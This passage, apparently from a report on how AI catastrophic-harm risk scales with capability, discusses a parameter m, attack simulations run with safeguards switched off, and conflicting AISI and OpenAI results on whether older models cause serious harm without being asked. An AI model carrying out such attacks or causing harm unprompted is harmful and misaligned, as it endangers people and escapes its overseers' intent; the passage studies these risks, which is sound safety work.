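For catastrophic harm, it is well established that weaker models fail at attacks that stronger ones can complete, but less certain that *m* is below one overall. The simulations had no defenders and ran with safeguards switched off, whereas in real use the strongest models have the best filters and an open-weight model may have none. The AISI and OpenAI results also conflict on whether an older model is more likely to cause serious harm without being asked. No one has observed a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe, so any value of *m* for such harm is extrapolated from tests of ability and behaviour.
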